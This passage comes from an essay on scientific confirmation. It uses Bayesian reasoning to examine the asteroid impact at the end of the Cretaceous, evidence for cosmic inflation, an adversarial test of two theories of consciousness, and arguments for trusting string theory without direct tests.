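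Fresnel's case is similar. To derive the bright spot, he had to assume that light from different points around the object's edge interferes as waves do, but he didn't have to assume a medium for the waves to travel through. Worrall has argued that when a theory is replaced, mainly its mathematical structure survives. Some of Fresnel's equations, for instance, reappear in the electromagnetic theory that replaced his.

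This is a much better position than believing whole theories, and it resembles the repairs that Gemes and Schurz made to the hypothetico-deductive account. On this view, the ether, like the claim that the Earth is a disc, is an addition that the prediction doesn't need. But as Stanford's example of Maxwell showed, the ether didn't look unnecessary at the time.

Selective realists could try to identify the necessary parts of a theory in advance by asking how much of it they can remove and still derive the prediction. But it is unclear where they should stop. They could remove the ether from Fresnel's derivation and keep the waves, or remove the waves too and keep only the equations for the brightness of the light at each point on a screen. The prediction would still follow from those equations, but the remaining theory would make no claim about anything unobservable, so van Fraassen could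 accept it too.

Ptolemy's theory raises the same problem. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the small circle he added to each planet's path reproduces the effect of the Earth's own motion around the sun. A realist can point out that Ptolemy was right about how these planets move relative to the Earth. But much of his success was in predicting the directions in which we see the planets, and those are observable. If we keep only the true parts of his theory, little may be left that goes beyond what astronomers could see.

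Leconte concluded in 2017 that a theory's predictive success justifies believing only that some part of the theory is true, and doesn't show which part. This conclusion fits the historical cases well, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular particle exists.

Separate evidence for the particular claim can help with that. Magnus and Callender distinguish "wholesale" arguments, which concern all successful theories at once, from "retail" arguments about particular things such as atoms. Scientists came to believe in atoms because of evidence like Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittery motion of tiny particles in a liquid, not because most theories about atoms had turned out to be true.

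Retail arguments may need base rates too, but scientists can often measure or calculate them. Physicists looking for the W boson had to consider how often other processes would produce events that looked the same, which they could estimate from separately tested theories of those processes. No one has a comparable way to estimate how often a false theory succeeds.

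## Testing theories of past events, the early universe and consciousness

Physicists looking for the W boson could produce more particle collisions when they needed more evidence. Geologists can't rerun a mass extinction, cosmologists can't rerun the beginning of the universe, and neuroscientists have no instrument that detects consciousness. Researchers in all three fields have still made falsifiable predictions, some of which failed.

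### The end of the Cretaceous

About 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, many species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported that rock from that time contains about 30 times the normal level of iridium in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in many meteorites. The team proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometers across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight that plants need.

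The iridium could also have come from a nearby exploding star, but the explosion should have left plutonium-244 too, and the team found none. Volcanoes were a more serious alternative, because some eruptions bring up iridium from deep inside the Earth.

An impact should have left other traces too. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues found shocked quartz in the same layer in Montana. Its grains contain sets of parallel damaged planes, which form under the extreme pressure of an impact or a nuclear explosion. A 10-kilometer asteroid should also have made a crater roughly 200 kilometers wide. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified one about 180 kilometers wide beneath Chicxulub, on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and later dating showed that it was the same age as the layer.

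We can estimate the prior for this hypothesis by counting, which is unusual in science. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of an impact in any particular 100,000 years is about 1 in 1,000. The likelihoods in the table are only guesses, but they show how three findings could overcome such a low prior.

| Finding | Probability if there was an impact | Probability if there was not | Probability of an impact afterward |
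|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium in many countries | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Shocked quartz in the same layer | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Crater of the right size and age | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The crater has a probability of only 0.3 in the first column because the asteroid would probably have landed in the sea, and much of the seabed of that time has since sunk into the Earth's interior. Failure to find a crater would therefore have been only weak evidence against an impact, lowering the probability of an impact from 0.80 to 0.74.

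The calculation also assumes that the findings are independent, apart from their connection to the impact. Using the impact as their main example, Forber and Griffith (2011) argue that strong support for claims about the distant past comes from agreement between several independent lines of evidence, and that the conditions for such support are strict. A thousand more iridium measurements would do little to rule out volcanoes if eruptions could also spread iridium around the world.

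### The smoking gun

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues against the view that historical sciences are inferior because nobody can test a claim about the remote past in a controlled experiment, for example in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (2013). She summarizes her account in a short statement for SERC (2012), a website for science teachers. Researchers, she says, first propose several possible causes for some puzzling traces. They then look for a "smoking gun," a further trace that makes one or more of these causes a better explanation of all the evidence than the others. In Bayesian terms, a smoking gun is a trace with very different likelihoods under the rival causes. Shocked quartz is an example, because volcanoes might explain the iridium but would hardly ever produce quartz damaged in this way.

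Cleland's account depends on the principle of the common cause. If things that would rarely occur together by chance do occur together, they probably have a common cause. Suppose that one rock layer in 100 has a large excess of iridium and one in 1,000 has shocked quartz. If the causes were unrelated, only about one layer in 100,000 would have both.

Critics have asked what justifies this principle. In *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland bases it on a physical fact called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually has many effects, and an investigator can work out that it happened from just a few of them. For example, an investigator can recognize an explosion from a small part of the debris, but could not have predicted it from an equally small part of the conditions beforehand. This asymmetry explains why geologists can learn so much from a damaged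 record. It doesn't guarantee that useful traces will survive, and the first human speech seems to have left very few.

Cleland also holds that prediction plays only a minor part in historical science. Turner (2013) objects in *Historical geology* that she defines prediction too narrowly, and the crater supports his objection. The impact was long past, but the hypothesis implied that geologists might still find a crater.

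### Did the impact cause the extinction?

Most vertebrate paleontologists came to accept that there had been an impact but denied that it explained the extinction, partly because dinosaur fossils seemed to become scarcer before the iridium layer. In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that a sudden extinction can look gradual in the fossil record. The last fossil we find of a rare species is usually much older than its last living member, so many species will seem to disappear early. A gradual-looking record is therefore likely whether the extinction was sudden or gradual, and gives little reason to prefer either hypothesis.

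The timing is much better evidence. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues dated the impact and the extinction to within about 32,000 years of each other. If the two were unrelated, the chance of an impact that close, before or after, was about 1 in 1,600. Scientists could have looked for such a coincidence at any of five great mass extinctions, which raises the chance of finding at least one, but only to about 1 in 300.

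The main rival explanation is a long series of enormous volcanic eruptions in India, which also overlapped with the extinction. Eruptions on this scale have begun roughly every 25 million years and can last a million years, so the chance of one being under way at any given time was about 1 in 25. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence for the volcanic explanation than the impact's timing is for the asteroid. But the volcanic explanation has a higher prior probability, because similar eruptions coincided with other mass extinctions and no other great extinction has a well-established link to an impact.

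Pincelli Hull and colleagues reported in 2020 that most of the gas from the Indian eruptions escaped well before the extinction, which favors the impact as the main cause. The eruptions may still have weakened some species or slowed the recovery. The evidence makes it almost certain that an asteroid hit, and probable that the impact was the main cause of the extinction.

### Cosmic inflation

According to the theory of inflation, which Alan Guth proposed around 1980, the universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of its first second. In most versions, the energy of an unknown field drove this expansion. Theorists can choose how the energy depends on the field's value, and each choice gives a different version of inflation.

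Most simple versions predict that space is almost exactly flat, meaning that the ordinary rules of geometry hold over vast distances. They also predict that the early universe had slight variations in density, which later grew into galaxies. The variations should follow a bell curve and be almost equally strong at every scale. Observations of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, agree with these predictions. Data from the Planck satellite, combined with galaxy surveys, show that space is flat to within a fraction of a percent.

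It is less clear how surprising these results should have been. Guth had designed inflation partly to explain why space is so close to flat. But in the mid-1990s astronomers could find only about a third of the matter that a flat universe seemed to require, so the prediction looked likely to fail. Some theorists then developed versions of inflation in which space is curved. Dark energy, discovered in 1998, made up the missing two-thirds, and the original prediction turned out to be right. This gives inflation some support, though less than if every version had implied flatness.

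Near-equal variations weren't very surprising either, because Edward Harrison and Yakov Zel'dovich had proposed exactly equal ones before anyone thought of inflation. A more useful test is whether the variations depart slightly from equality, as most versions of inflation imply. Cosmologists measure this departure with the spectral index, which is 1 if the variations are equally strong at every scale and less than 1 if they are stronger at larger scales. Planck measured it as 0.9651 ± 0.0044, about eight standard errors below 1, which counts heavily against exact equality.

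### The newest measurements

Different versions of inflation predict slightly different values for the index. In a popular version by Alexei Starobinsky, the index is 1 − 2/N, where N measures how much the universe expanded after the variations we now observe formed. N is usually between 50 and 60, and N = 60 gives an index of 0.967.

*Shifted Hybrid Realization of Non-Minimal Higgs Inflation in Light of ACT DR6* (2026) collects recent measurements from Planck, the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT), the South Pole Telescope (SPT) and DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies. The last column shows how far each result is from Starobinsky's value.

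| Data | Spectral index | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planck | 0.9651 ± 0.0044 | 0.4 |
| Planck, ACT and SPT | 0.9679 ± 0.0033 | 0.4 |
| Planck, ACT and first DESI release | 0.9743 ± 0.0034 | 2.2 |
| Planck, ACT, SPT and second DESI release | 0.9726 ± 0.0028 | 2.1 |

*The spectrum of $n_s$ constraints from DESI and CMB data* (2025) likewise finds that the full combination of data disfavors Starobinsky's version by more than two standard errors. It also disfavors Higgs inflation, in which the Higgs field drives the expansion, and a related family called exponential α-attractors. These had been among the most popular versions of inflation.

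Suppose another version predicts an index of 0.975. Planck's result alone favors Starobinsky's version by about 12 to 1, but the combined result from Planck, ACT and the first DESI release favors the other version by about the same ratio.

The change comes mainly from DESI, which measures distances to galaxies. These distances affect the estimate of the index only through the standard model of cosmology. Under that model, the second DESI release disagrees with the combined microwave data by 2.8 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce only about once in 200 tries. One of the data sets may contain an error, or the standard model may be wrong. Until cosmologists know which, they have good reason not to use the combined value to rule out versions of inflation.

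The other important number is the tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, which compares the strength of gravitational waves from inflation with that of the density variations. Nobody has detected these waves. *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating from Planck, BICEP/Keck, ACT* (2025) gives an upper limit on r of 0.038 at 95% confidence, which relies on data from the BICEP/Keck telescopes at the South Pole. *Constraints on the canonical single-field slow-roll inflation model from observations* (2025) finds that adding DESI's second data release doesn't tighten the limit.

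This limit excludes one of the simplest versions of inflation, in which the energy grows with the square of the field. That version implies the same index as Starobinsky's but a ratio of 8/N, or 0.13. Starobinsky's ratio is 12/N², or about 0.003, which is far too small for current telescopes to detect.

### Can inflation fit anything?

Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb argued in 2013 that Planck's results counted against inflation, because the surviving versions need more special starting conditions than the simple versions they replaced. In a 2017 article in *Scientific American*, they went further and said that inflation "cannot be evaluated using the scientific method." Theorists can adjust the field's energy to fit almost any result. In many versions, inflation always continues somewhere, producing endless regions of space, and every possible outcome occurs in some of them.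 Without an agreed way to weigh these regions, we can't calculate how probable inflation makes anything we observe.

In a published reply, Guth, Andrei Linde and 31 other physicists said that a theory can be testable even if some of its predictions depend on adjustable parameters. The standard model of particle physics has at least 19 such parameters, and physicists still regard it as scientific. Experiments have also ruled out many versions of inflation, while the predictions that most versions share have succeeded.

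The reply is right that particular versions are testable, but the comparison with particle physics is too generous to inflation. Physicists use the standard model's parameters to predict thousands of further results, whereas inflation has so far had few numbers to explain. *On the Present Status of Inflationary Cosmology* (2025), a review of which versions fit the data, describes one with three parameters that can match any spectral index, any tensor-to-scalar ratio and any overall strength of the density variations. If that version fits the measured values, we learn how to set its parameters but gain almost no reason to believe in inflation.

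Excluding some versions of inflation can make inflation as a whole less probable, so the charge that it can fit anything also goes too far. Suppose inflation has a probability of 0.8, half of which belongs to versions with gravitational waves strong enough to detect. The other 0.2 belongs to a rival that implies no detectable waves. If a search finds none, the probability of inflation falls to 0.67. Ijjas and Steinhardt favor such a rival, in which the universe contracted slowly and then bounced. Its supporters have also found ways to obtain flat space and a spectral index slightly below 1. These observations therefore support inflation much more strongly against having no explanation than against a bounce.

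The objection about endless regions is harder to answer. Defenders admit that there is no agreed way to weigh the regions, but they think cosmologists can still work out what a given version of the theory implies for a region like ours. If the defenders are wrong, the likelihoods in these calculations have no clear meaning.

### Two theories of consciousness

Theories of consciousness yield testable predictions only when combined with assumptions about the brain and about what people are experiencing. According to integrated information theory (IIT), a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a unified whole. Its supporters think the relevant part of the human brain is mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a burst of activity called ignition. The theory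 gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central role in this broadcast.

Supporters of each theory had mostly run their own experiments and found what they expected. Adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this by having rivals agree on an experiment, and on what would count against each side, before anyone sees the data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman began promoting the practice in 2001.

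The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of both theories and neutral researchers. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan for their experiment in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The results appeared in *Nature* two years later as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each while watching for a few target images. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

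Neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. They used a third of the data from the two kinds of scan to refine their methods and the rest for the final test.

| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front. **Passed** | Also at the front. **Passed for category, mostly failed for orientation** |
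| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. **Passed, but not for orientation** | Ignition at the front when the image appears and again when it disappears. **Only the first occurred** |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, throughout. **Failed** | Front and back, briefly. **Failed on the agreed measure** |

A computer could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% of the time using those at the front, where guessing would give 50%. It could also tell which way a face was turned, but only with signals from the back. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the two bursts that workspace theory predicted. The front and back did synchronize briefly, as workspace theory implies, on a different measure of synchrony that the researchers hadn't chosen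 in advance.

The successful predictions gave little support to either theory in particular, and the consortium acknowledged that other theories made them too. If lasting activity at the back of the brain is 90% probable under IIT and 80% probable under its rivals taken together, finding it would raise the probability of IIT only from 50% to 53%. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading defender of workspace theory, wrote in a statement published with the results that any physiologist would have expected this activity, since cells in these areas respond to images even under general anesthesia.

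### What the failures showed

Each side blamed its failed predictions on auxiliary assumptions. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who defend IIT, said the experiment had probably missed the lasting synchrony because it had too few electrodes in the first visual areas of the cortex (12, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex). They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

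Dehaene questioned whether people had stayed conscious of each image until it disappeared. They may have noticed it, started thinking about something else and paid no attention to its disappearance, which was never relevant to their task. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace*, a later defense of the theory, adds that every image was clearly visible. The experiment therefore couldn't test the theory's central claims, which are about the difference between conscious and unconscious perception.

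The missing second burst counts less against workspace theory the more plausible Dehaene's explanation is. Suppose the theory starts with a probability of 0.5 and implies the burst only if people consciously noticed the image disappear. Suppose also that if the theory is false, there is a 90% chance of finding no burst. Finding no burst then lowers the theory's probability to 0.25 if we were 70% sure that people noticed, and to about 0.05 if we were 95% sure.

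Poor equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the electrodes at the front recorded strong responses when the same images appeared. The doubt about what people noticed is more reasonable, but it would carry more weight if Dehaene had raised it before the results. He has proposed measuring how long people keep an image in mind, which would test the doubt separately. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with monkeys and mice in which workspace theory makes no strong prediction about an image's disappearance. This protects the theory from a second failure of the same kind, but it also means that part of the experiment can give the theory less support.

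The experiment didn't put either theory's most distinctive claim at risk. The researchers couldn't directly test IIT's mathematics or the workspace, so they tested proposals about where in the brain each might be found. A defender can change the proposed location and keep the rest of the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, concludes that the experiment's more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories.

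### Scoring the contest

Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner and called for a quantitative way to combine results of different kinds. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023) had already proposed one in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*. They think adversarial collaborations have focused too much on refuting theories. They propose that each side instead turn its theory into a model that assigns probabilities to the possible results. Researchers can then use Bayes factors to compare the models and add up the evidence from many experiments, including those that are inconclusive on their own.

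*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of theories of consciousness in which people will judge distances, areas and movements near the eye's blind spot. The brain's map of the visual field is different there, so IIT implies that the surrounding space should seem distorted, and perhaps smaller. Two rival theories imply little or no distortion, because the brain's internal model of the world should compensate.

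Suppose IIT makes every amount of shrinkage from 0% to 10% equally probable, a rival theory predicts none, and measurements have a standard error of 1 percentage point. If people judge distances across the blind spot to be 0.5% shorter, the Bayes factor favors the rival by about 5 to 1. If they judge them to be 3% shorter, it favors IIT by about 23 to 1. Either result would support one theory over the other without refuting either.

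These scores depend on the probabilities each side chooses. If IIT's defenders had spread their prediction over 0% to 20%, a result of 0.5% would have counted against them twice as strongly, and a result of 3% would have favored them only half as much. Both sides therefore need to commit to their probabilities in advance, which is hard when an experiment suits one theory better than the others. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* points out that the other theories may need extra assumptions to predict anything, which leaves little confidence in their predictions.

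The method also compares only the theories included in a collaboration. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* counts more than two dozen theories of consciousness and notes that each collaboration takes years, costs a great deal and covers only a few.

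## Support for theories with no direct tests: string theory

String theory is a proposed theory of all the forces of nature. No experiment has tested its distinctive predictions, and none is in prospect, whereas neuroscientists can at least run experiments on theories of consciousness, even if the results are hard to interpret. Many of string theory's supporters trust it anyway. Joseph Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5%, a figure that Rovelli (2016) quotes with disbelief in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*.

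String theory treats electrons and other elementary particles as tiny extended strings, whereas physicists traditionally treat them as points. Physicists first developed the theory to describe the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Their main interest later shifted to gravity, as *myPhysmatics* (2025) recounts, because the theory seemed to offer a way to combine gravity with quantum theory.

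Strings should become visible only at energies of around 10^16 TeV. In *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, Nowry (2024) compares this with the 13 TeV that particle accelerators can reach, which is nearly a thousand trillion times lower.

In *Visions in Quantum Gravity* (2024), Thomas Van Riet argues that string theory does make predictions, since it clearly implies that we would see strings at high enough energies. It is harder to derive predictions that we could check at lower energies. According to *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025), nobody knows the theory's fundamental equations of motion, so nobody can derive its observable consequences directly from its basic principles. The mathematics also seems to allow about 10^500 kinds of universe with different physical constants. Unless physicists can show that the theory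 favors some of these over others, measuring a constant will hardly count for or against it.

### Evidence about the search for theories

Richard Dawid thinks physicists can have good reasons to trust string theory before anyone tests it. These reasons are observations about research, not about strings, and he calls the support they give non-empirical or meta-empirical confirmation. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid 2017) sets out three arguments of this kind.

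The no-alternatives argument is that scientists have searched hard and long for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.

According to the argument from unexpected explanations, a theory gains support when it explains things it was not developed to explain. String theorists hoped to remove the infinities that appear when physicists treat gravity like the other forces. They found that the theory implies gravity. For certain black holes, it also explains why entropy, a measure of how many internal states a black hole could have, is proportional to surface area.

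The meta-inductive argument is that earlier theories in the field that met similar conditions have tended to prove right. The favorite example is the Higgs boson. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger point out in a blog post that physicists had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that it existed, because they saw no alternative. Physicists found it in 2012. Their earlier confidence was in the general mechanism, not in any particular model of it.

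Dawid links all three arguments to the hypothesis that very few possible theories fit what we already know and make different predictions from one another. If this hypothesis is true, a search for alternatives would probably fail. A theory that solves one problem would probably solve others, because there would be more problems than theories to solve them. And the theories scientists find would often pass their tests.

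He accepts that each argument is weak on its own. Scientists may have found no alternatives because they weren't clever enough. A theory may solve several problems because the problems are connected for reasons unrelated to it. And a record of past successes is a poor guide to a theory unlike the earlier ones. But he thinks the arguments can make up for one another's weaknesses. A lack of cleverness, for example, would not explain why so many of a field's predictions came true.

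### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failing to find alternatives can support a theory in the Bayesian sense. They use four variables:

- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate.
- Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them.
- D is the difficulty of the problem, which covers everything else that affects whether scientists would find an alternative, including their skill.
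- F is the fact that scientists have not found any.

An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments. Changing the value of a parameter doesn't produce a new theory. The theorem has five conditions:

1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning F tells us nothing more about T.
2. D and Y are independent.
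3. F does not become more probable as the number of alternatives grows, or less probable as the problem gets harder.
4. T does not become more probable as the number of alternatives grows.
5. For at least one pair of possible values of Y, the smaller number makes T more probable and, at some level of difficulty, makes F more probable too.

It follows that P(T given F) > P(T). The proof compares the possible numbers of alternatives two at a time. In each pair, the smaller number makes both F and T at least as probable as the larger one does, and in at least one pair it makes both more probable, so F and T are positively correlated. The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that doesn't need the second condition.

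Suppose there is a 30% chance that a theory T has no rivals, in which case it must be right, and a 70% chance that it has three equally good rivals, in which case it has a 25% chance of being right. The initial probability of T is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.475. The table shows how much this probability should rise if scientists look for rivals and find none.

| Chance that the search would miss existing rivals | Probability of no rivals, given F | Probability of T, given F |
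|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.48 |

T rises in every row, as the theorem guarantees, but in the last row it rises by less than 0.01.

### How large is the support?

Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that F may support T less than it supports the hypothesis that the problem is hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a search would miss existing rivals 5% of the time if it is easy and 95% of the time if it is hard. Finding no rivals then raises the probability of T from 0.475 to 0.60, but raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.5 to 0.74.

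Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that a defense of string theory needs more than negligible support, which the theorem can't guarantee. If the chance of no rivals in the example were 0.1% instead of 30%, finding none in a search that would miss rivals half the time would raise the probability of T by less than 0.001. Menon thinks the argument gives significant support only if someone chooses the priors for that purpose. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful field.

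This reply relies mostly on the field's record. Suppose we conclude from the record that there is an 80% chance that T has no rivals. T's probability is then 0.85 before we search for rivals. If the search finds none, but would miss existing rivals half the time, that probability rises only to 0.92. Nearly all our confidence would come from the earlier theories, so it matters a great deal whether string theory resembles them.

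String theory's resemblance to the Higgs case is doubtful. The Higgs mechanism was part of a theory that had already made successful predictions, such as the mass of the W boson. String theory has made none, and Dawid concedes that it is harder and less well understood than its predecessors. He argues from its unexpected explanations that physicists understand the subject well enough for the track record of earlier theories to apply. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) argues that general relativity is an awkward precedent too, because Einstein checked his work against Mercury's orbit as he developed it, and alternative theories existed at the time.

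### Does the theorem beg the question?

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, thinks the theorem can't persuade anyone who doubts that non-empirical evidence can support a theory. He questions the fourth condition, which makes a theory's probability depend on how many rivals it has. Scientists don't pick theories at random, and giving each possible theory an equal chance would require the principle of indifference, which has well-known problems.

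Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses each have a probability of 0.1, and a background hypothesis is true exactly when one of the first five is true. We then learn that the first hypothesis is false. This leaves fewer rivals, but it also makes the background hypothesis less probable. He argues that the probability of each of the second to fifth hypotheses should therefore fall slightly, to about 0.099.

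The counterexample fails because it counts the same evidence twice. The background hypothesis becomes less probable only because we have ruled out the first hypothesis. Once we conditionalize on that fact, the probability of each of the nine remaining hypotheses rises to 0.111, and the change in the background hypothesis's probability gives us no further evidence.

The broader objection is partly right, because the rules of probability don't require the fourth condition. Someone could reject the condition by claiming that scientists choose best when they have many possible theories to choose from, but that would be a strange thing to believe. Most people who doubt that non-empirical evidence can support a theory could accept that a scientist is less likely to choose a wrong theory when there are fewer wrong theories to choose from. The theorem would then give them a reason to change their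 minds, though it doesn't determine by how much.

### Rivals and assumptions

String theory does have competitors. The best known is loop quantum gravity, a quantum theory of gravity that Rovelli helped to develop. It is a rival to string theory as an account of quantum gravity, but it doesn't try to unify all the forces, so string theorists can still say that physicists have found no alternative that does.

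Rovelli points out that supporters of loop quantum gravity also call their theory "the only game in town," because it has no alternative under their assumptions. Any theory can be made to look unique by choosing suitable assumptions, and those assumptions may be wrong. The example above assumed that the right theory satisfies the constraints, so a theory without rivals had to be right. If there is only an even chance that the right theory satisfies them, and the search would miss rivals half the time, the probability of T is 0.30 instead of 0.60.

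*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that cautious scientists seldom say that a theory has no alternatives. They usually say that it is the best one available, or the only option left. This is a much weaker premise, because the theorem assumes that scientists have found no alternatives, whereas these claims allow that they found some and rejected them.

Dawid can answer that his standards do exclude some theories. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022), in *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*, apply them to Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), which a small group of physicists uses to explain how galaxies rotate without assuming unseen dark matter. MOND's supporters can argue that it has no alternatives only by requiring a theory to be falsifiable or to explain things in a certain way. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid hold that these requirements have no bearing on whether a theory is right.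 They also discount MOND's unexpected successes, because dark matter is a known alternative. MOND therefore fails Dawid's standards, but this verdict again depends on which requirements physicists accept when they count alternatives.

### The missing superpartners

String theory implies supersymmetry, according to which every known particle has a partner. From the late 1980s, many physicists expected accelerator experiments to find these superpartners. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have found none. Roughly speaking, they have ruled out superpartners that interact through the strong force up to masses of 3 TeV, and others up to 0.5 TeV.

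Rovelli counts this among string theory's failed predictions, along with a negative cosmological constant, departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimeter, and black holes at the collider. He says the missing particles alone should, by Bayesian standards, dramatically lower confidence in the theory.

Failing to find superpartners at a collider should lower string theory's probability only to the extent that the theory had led us to expect them. Suppose string theory starts with a probability of 0.5, and its rivals give superpartners within the collider's reach a probability of 10%. If string theory gives them 50%, finding none lowers the theory's probability to 0.36. If it gives them 15%, the theory's probability falls only to 0.49. String theory doesn't seem to favor light superpartners, so the smaller fall is more reasonable. For the same reason, finding superpartners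 would have supported the theory only a little.

In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) calculate how much confidence physicists should have lost in supersymmetry at fairly low energies. They consider four imaginary physicists with different attitudes.

| Physicist | Confidence before the collider | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Moderate who distrusts fine-tuning arguments | 0.63 | 0.54 |
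| Moderate | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Optimist | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The fine-tuning argument is that without supersymmetry, it is surprising that the energy scale of known particles is so far below that of quantum gravity. The falls in probability are modest because the Higgs boson turned out to be light, as supersymmetry implies, and because some versions of supersymmetry with heavier superpartners survive. The strengths of three forces also nearly meet at very high energies if superpartners exist, which supports supersymmetry for anyone who believes that those forces have a common origin.

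These figures depend heavily on the probability that something nobody has thought of explains the evidence. For the meeting of the forces, Dawid and Wells put this probability between 1.25% and 5%. Scientists have often missed serious rival theories, so even the pessimist's 5% may be too low.

The failure to find superpartners may hurt the field's record more than it hurts string theory directly. Physicists had trusted that these particles were within reach partly because of theoretical arguments, and Nowry argues that their absence undermines the meta-inductive argument. Anyone who counts the Higgs boson in favor of such arguments should also count the missing superpartners against them. The record then looks mixed, although two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate.

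### Would the ether have passed?

Nowry also argues that Dawid's arguments would have supported the ether. Maxwell's theory, which physicists understood in terms of the ether, unexpectedly united light with electricity and magnetism. Hendrik Lorentz later developed an ether theory to explain experiments on light, and it also helped explain measurements of the electron's mass. Dawid replies to such cases that only part of an ether theory, its wave equation, was responsible for its success. He thinks we can't divide string theory this way, so we have to accept or reject all of it. Nowry answers that physicists before Einstein also couldn't see how to remove the ether.

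The ether is a less damaging example than it seems if the question is whether a theory agrees with observations. The last ether theories made the same predictions as special relativity, so trusting them would not have led anyone to expect the wrong result. Nowry therefore imagines that experiments had stopped in the mid-nineteenth century. Physicists might then have trusted Fresnel's theory, in which moving matter partly drags the ether along. An experiment on light in flowing water supported this theory in 1851, but Michelson and Morley's experiment later counted against it. This is a better counterexample, but an imperfect one because George Stokes had proposed a rival theory in 1845, in which the Earth drags the nearby ether along completely.

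Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, finds another parallel in Victorian physics. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are rings of swirling ether. For about two decades, mostly British physicists and mathematicians applied the idea to gases, chemical bonds, light spectra and even gravity. Their work had little contact with experiment, which they blamed on the difficult mathematics. Thomson's collaborator Peter Tait thought the mathematics might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. The theory could in principle explain the spectrum of chlorine, but it could have explained a different spectrum just as well.

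When Kragh replaces "string" with "vortex" in a hopeful remark about string theory by the physicist Edward Witten, the result could pass for a Victorian's. The resemblance is a reason to be wary of enthusiasm, but it isn't a clear counterexample to Dawid, because much of the vortex theory's appeal was its beauty, and Dawid agrees that beauty is not evidence for a theory.

### Truth and agreement with future data

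Even if the no-alternatives argument succeeds, it supports only the theory's empirical adequacy, not the claim that strings exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger chose this weaker claim because anyone can invent endlessly many theories that make the same predictions, for example by adding a variable that has no effect. If these counted as alternatives, we would be certain that there were infinitely many, and the theorem would not apply. A constructive empiricist like van Fraassen could therefore accept the argument and remain undecided about whether strings exist.

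Dawid usually makes an even weaker claim. He calls a theory viable if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect within certain limits, such as up to a particular energy. A theory that predicts nothing within those limits is trivially viable. String theory's viability at the energies of today's accelerators would therefore tell us little about strings, and its viability at 10^16 TeV concerns experiments that nobody expects to perform.

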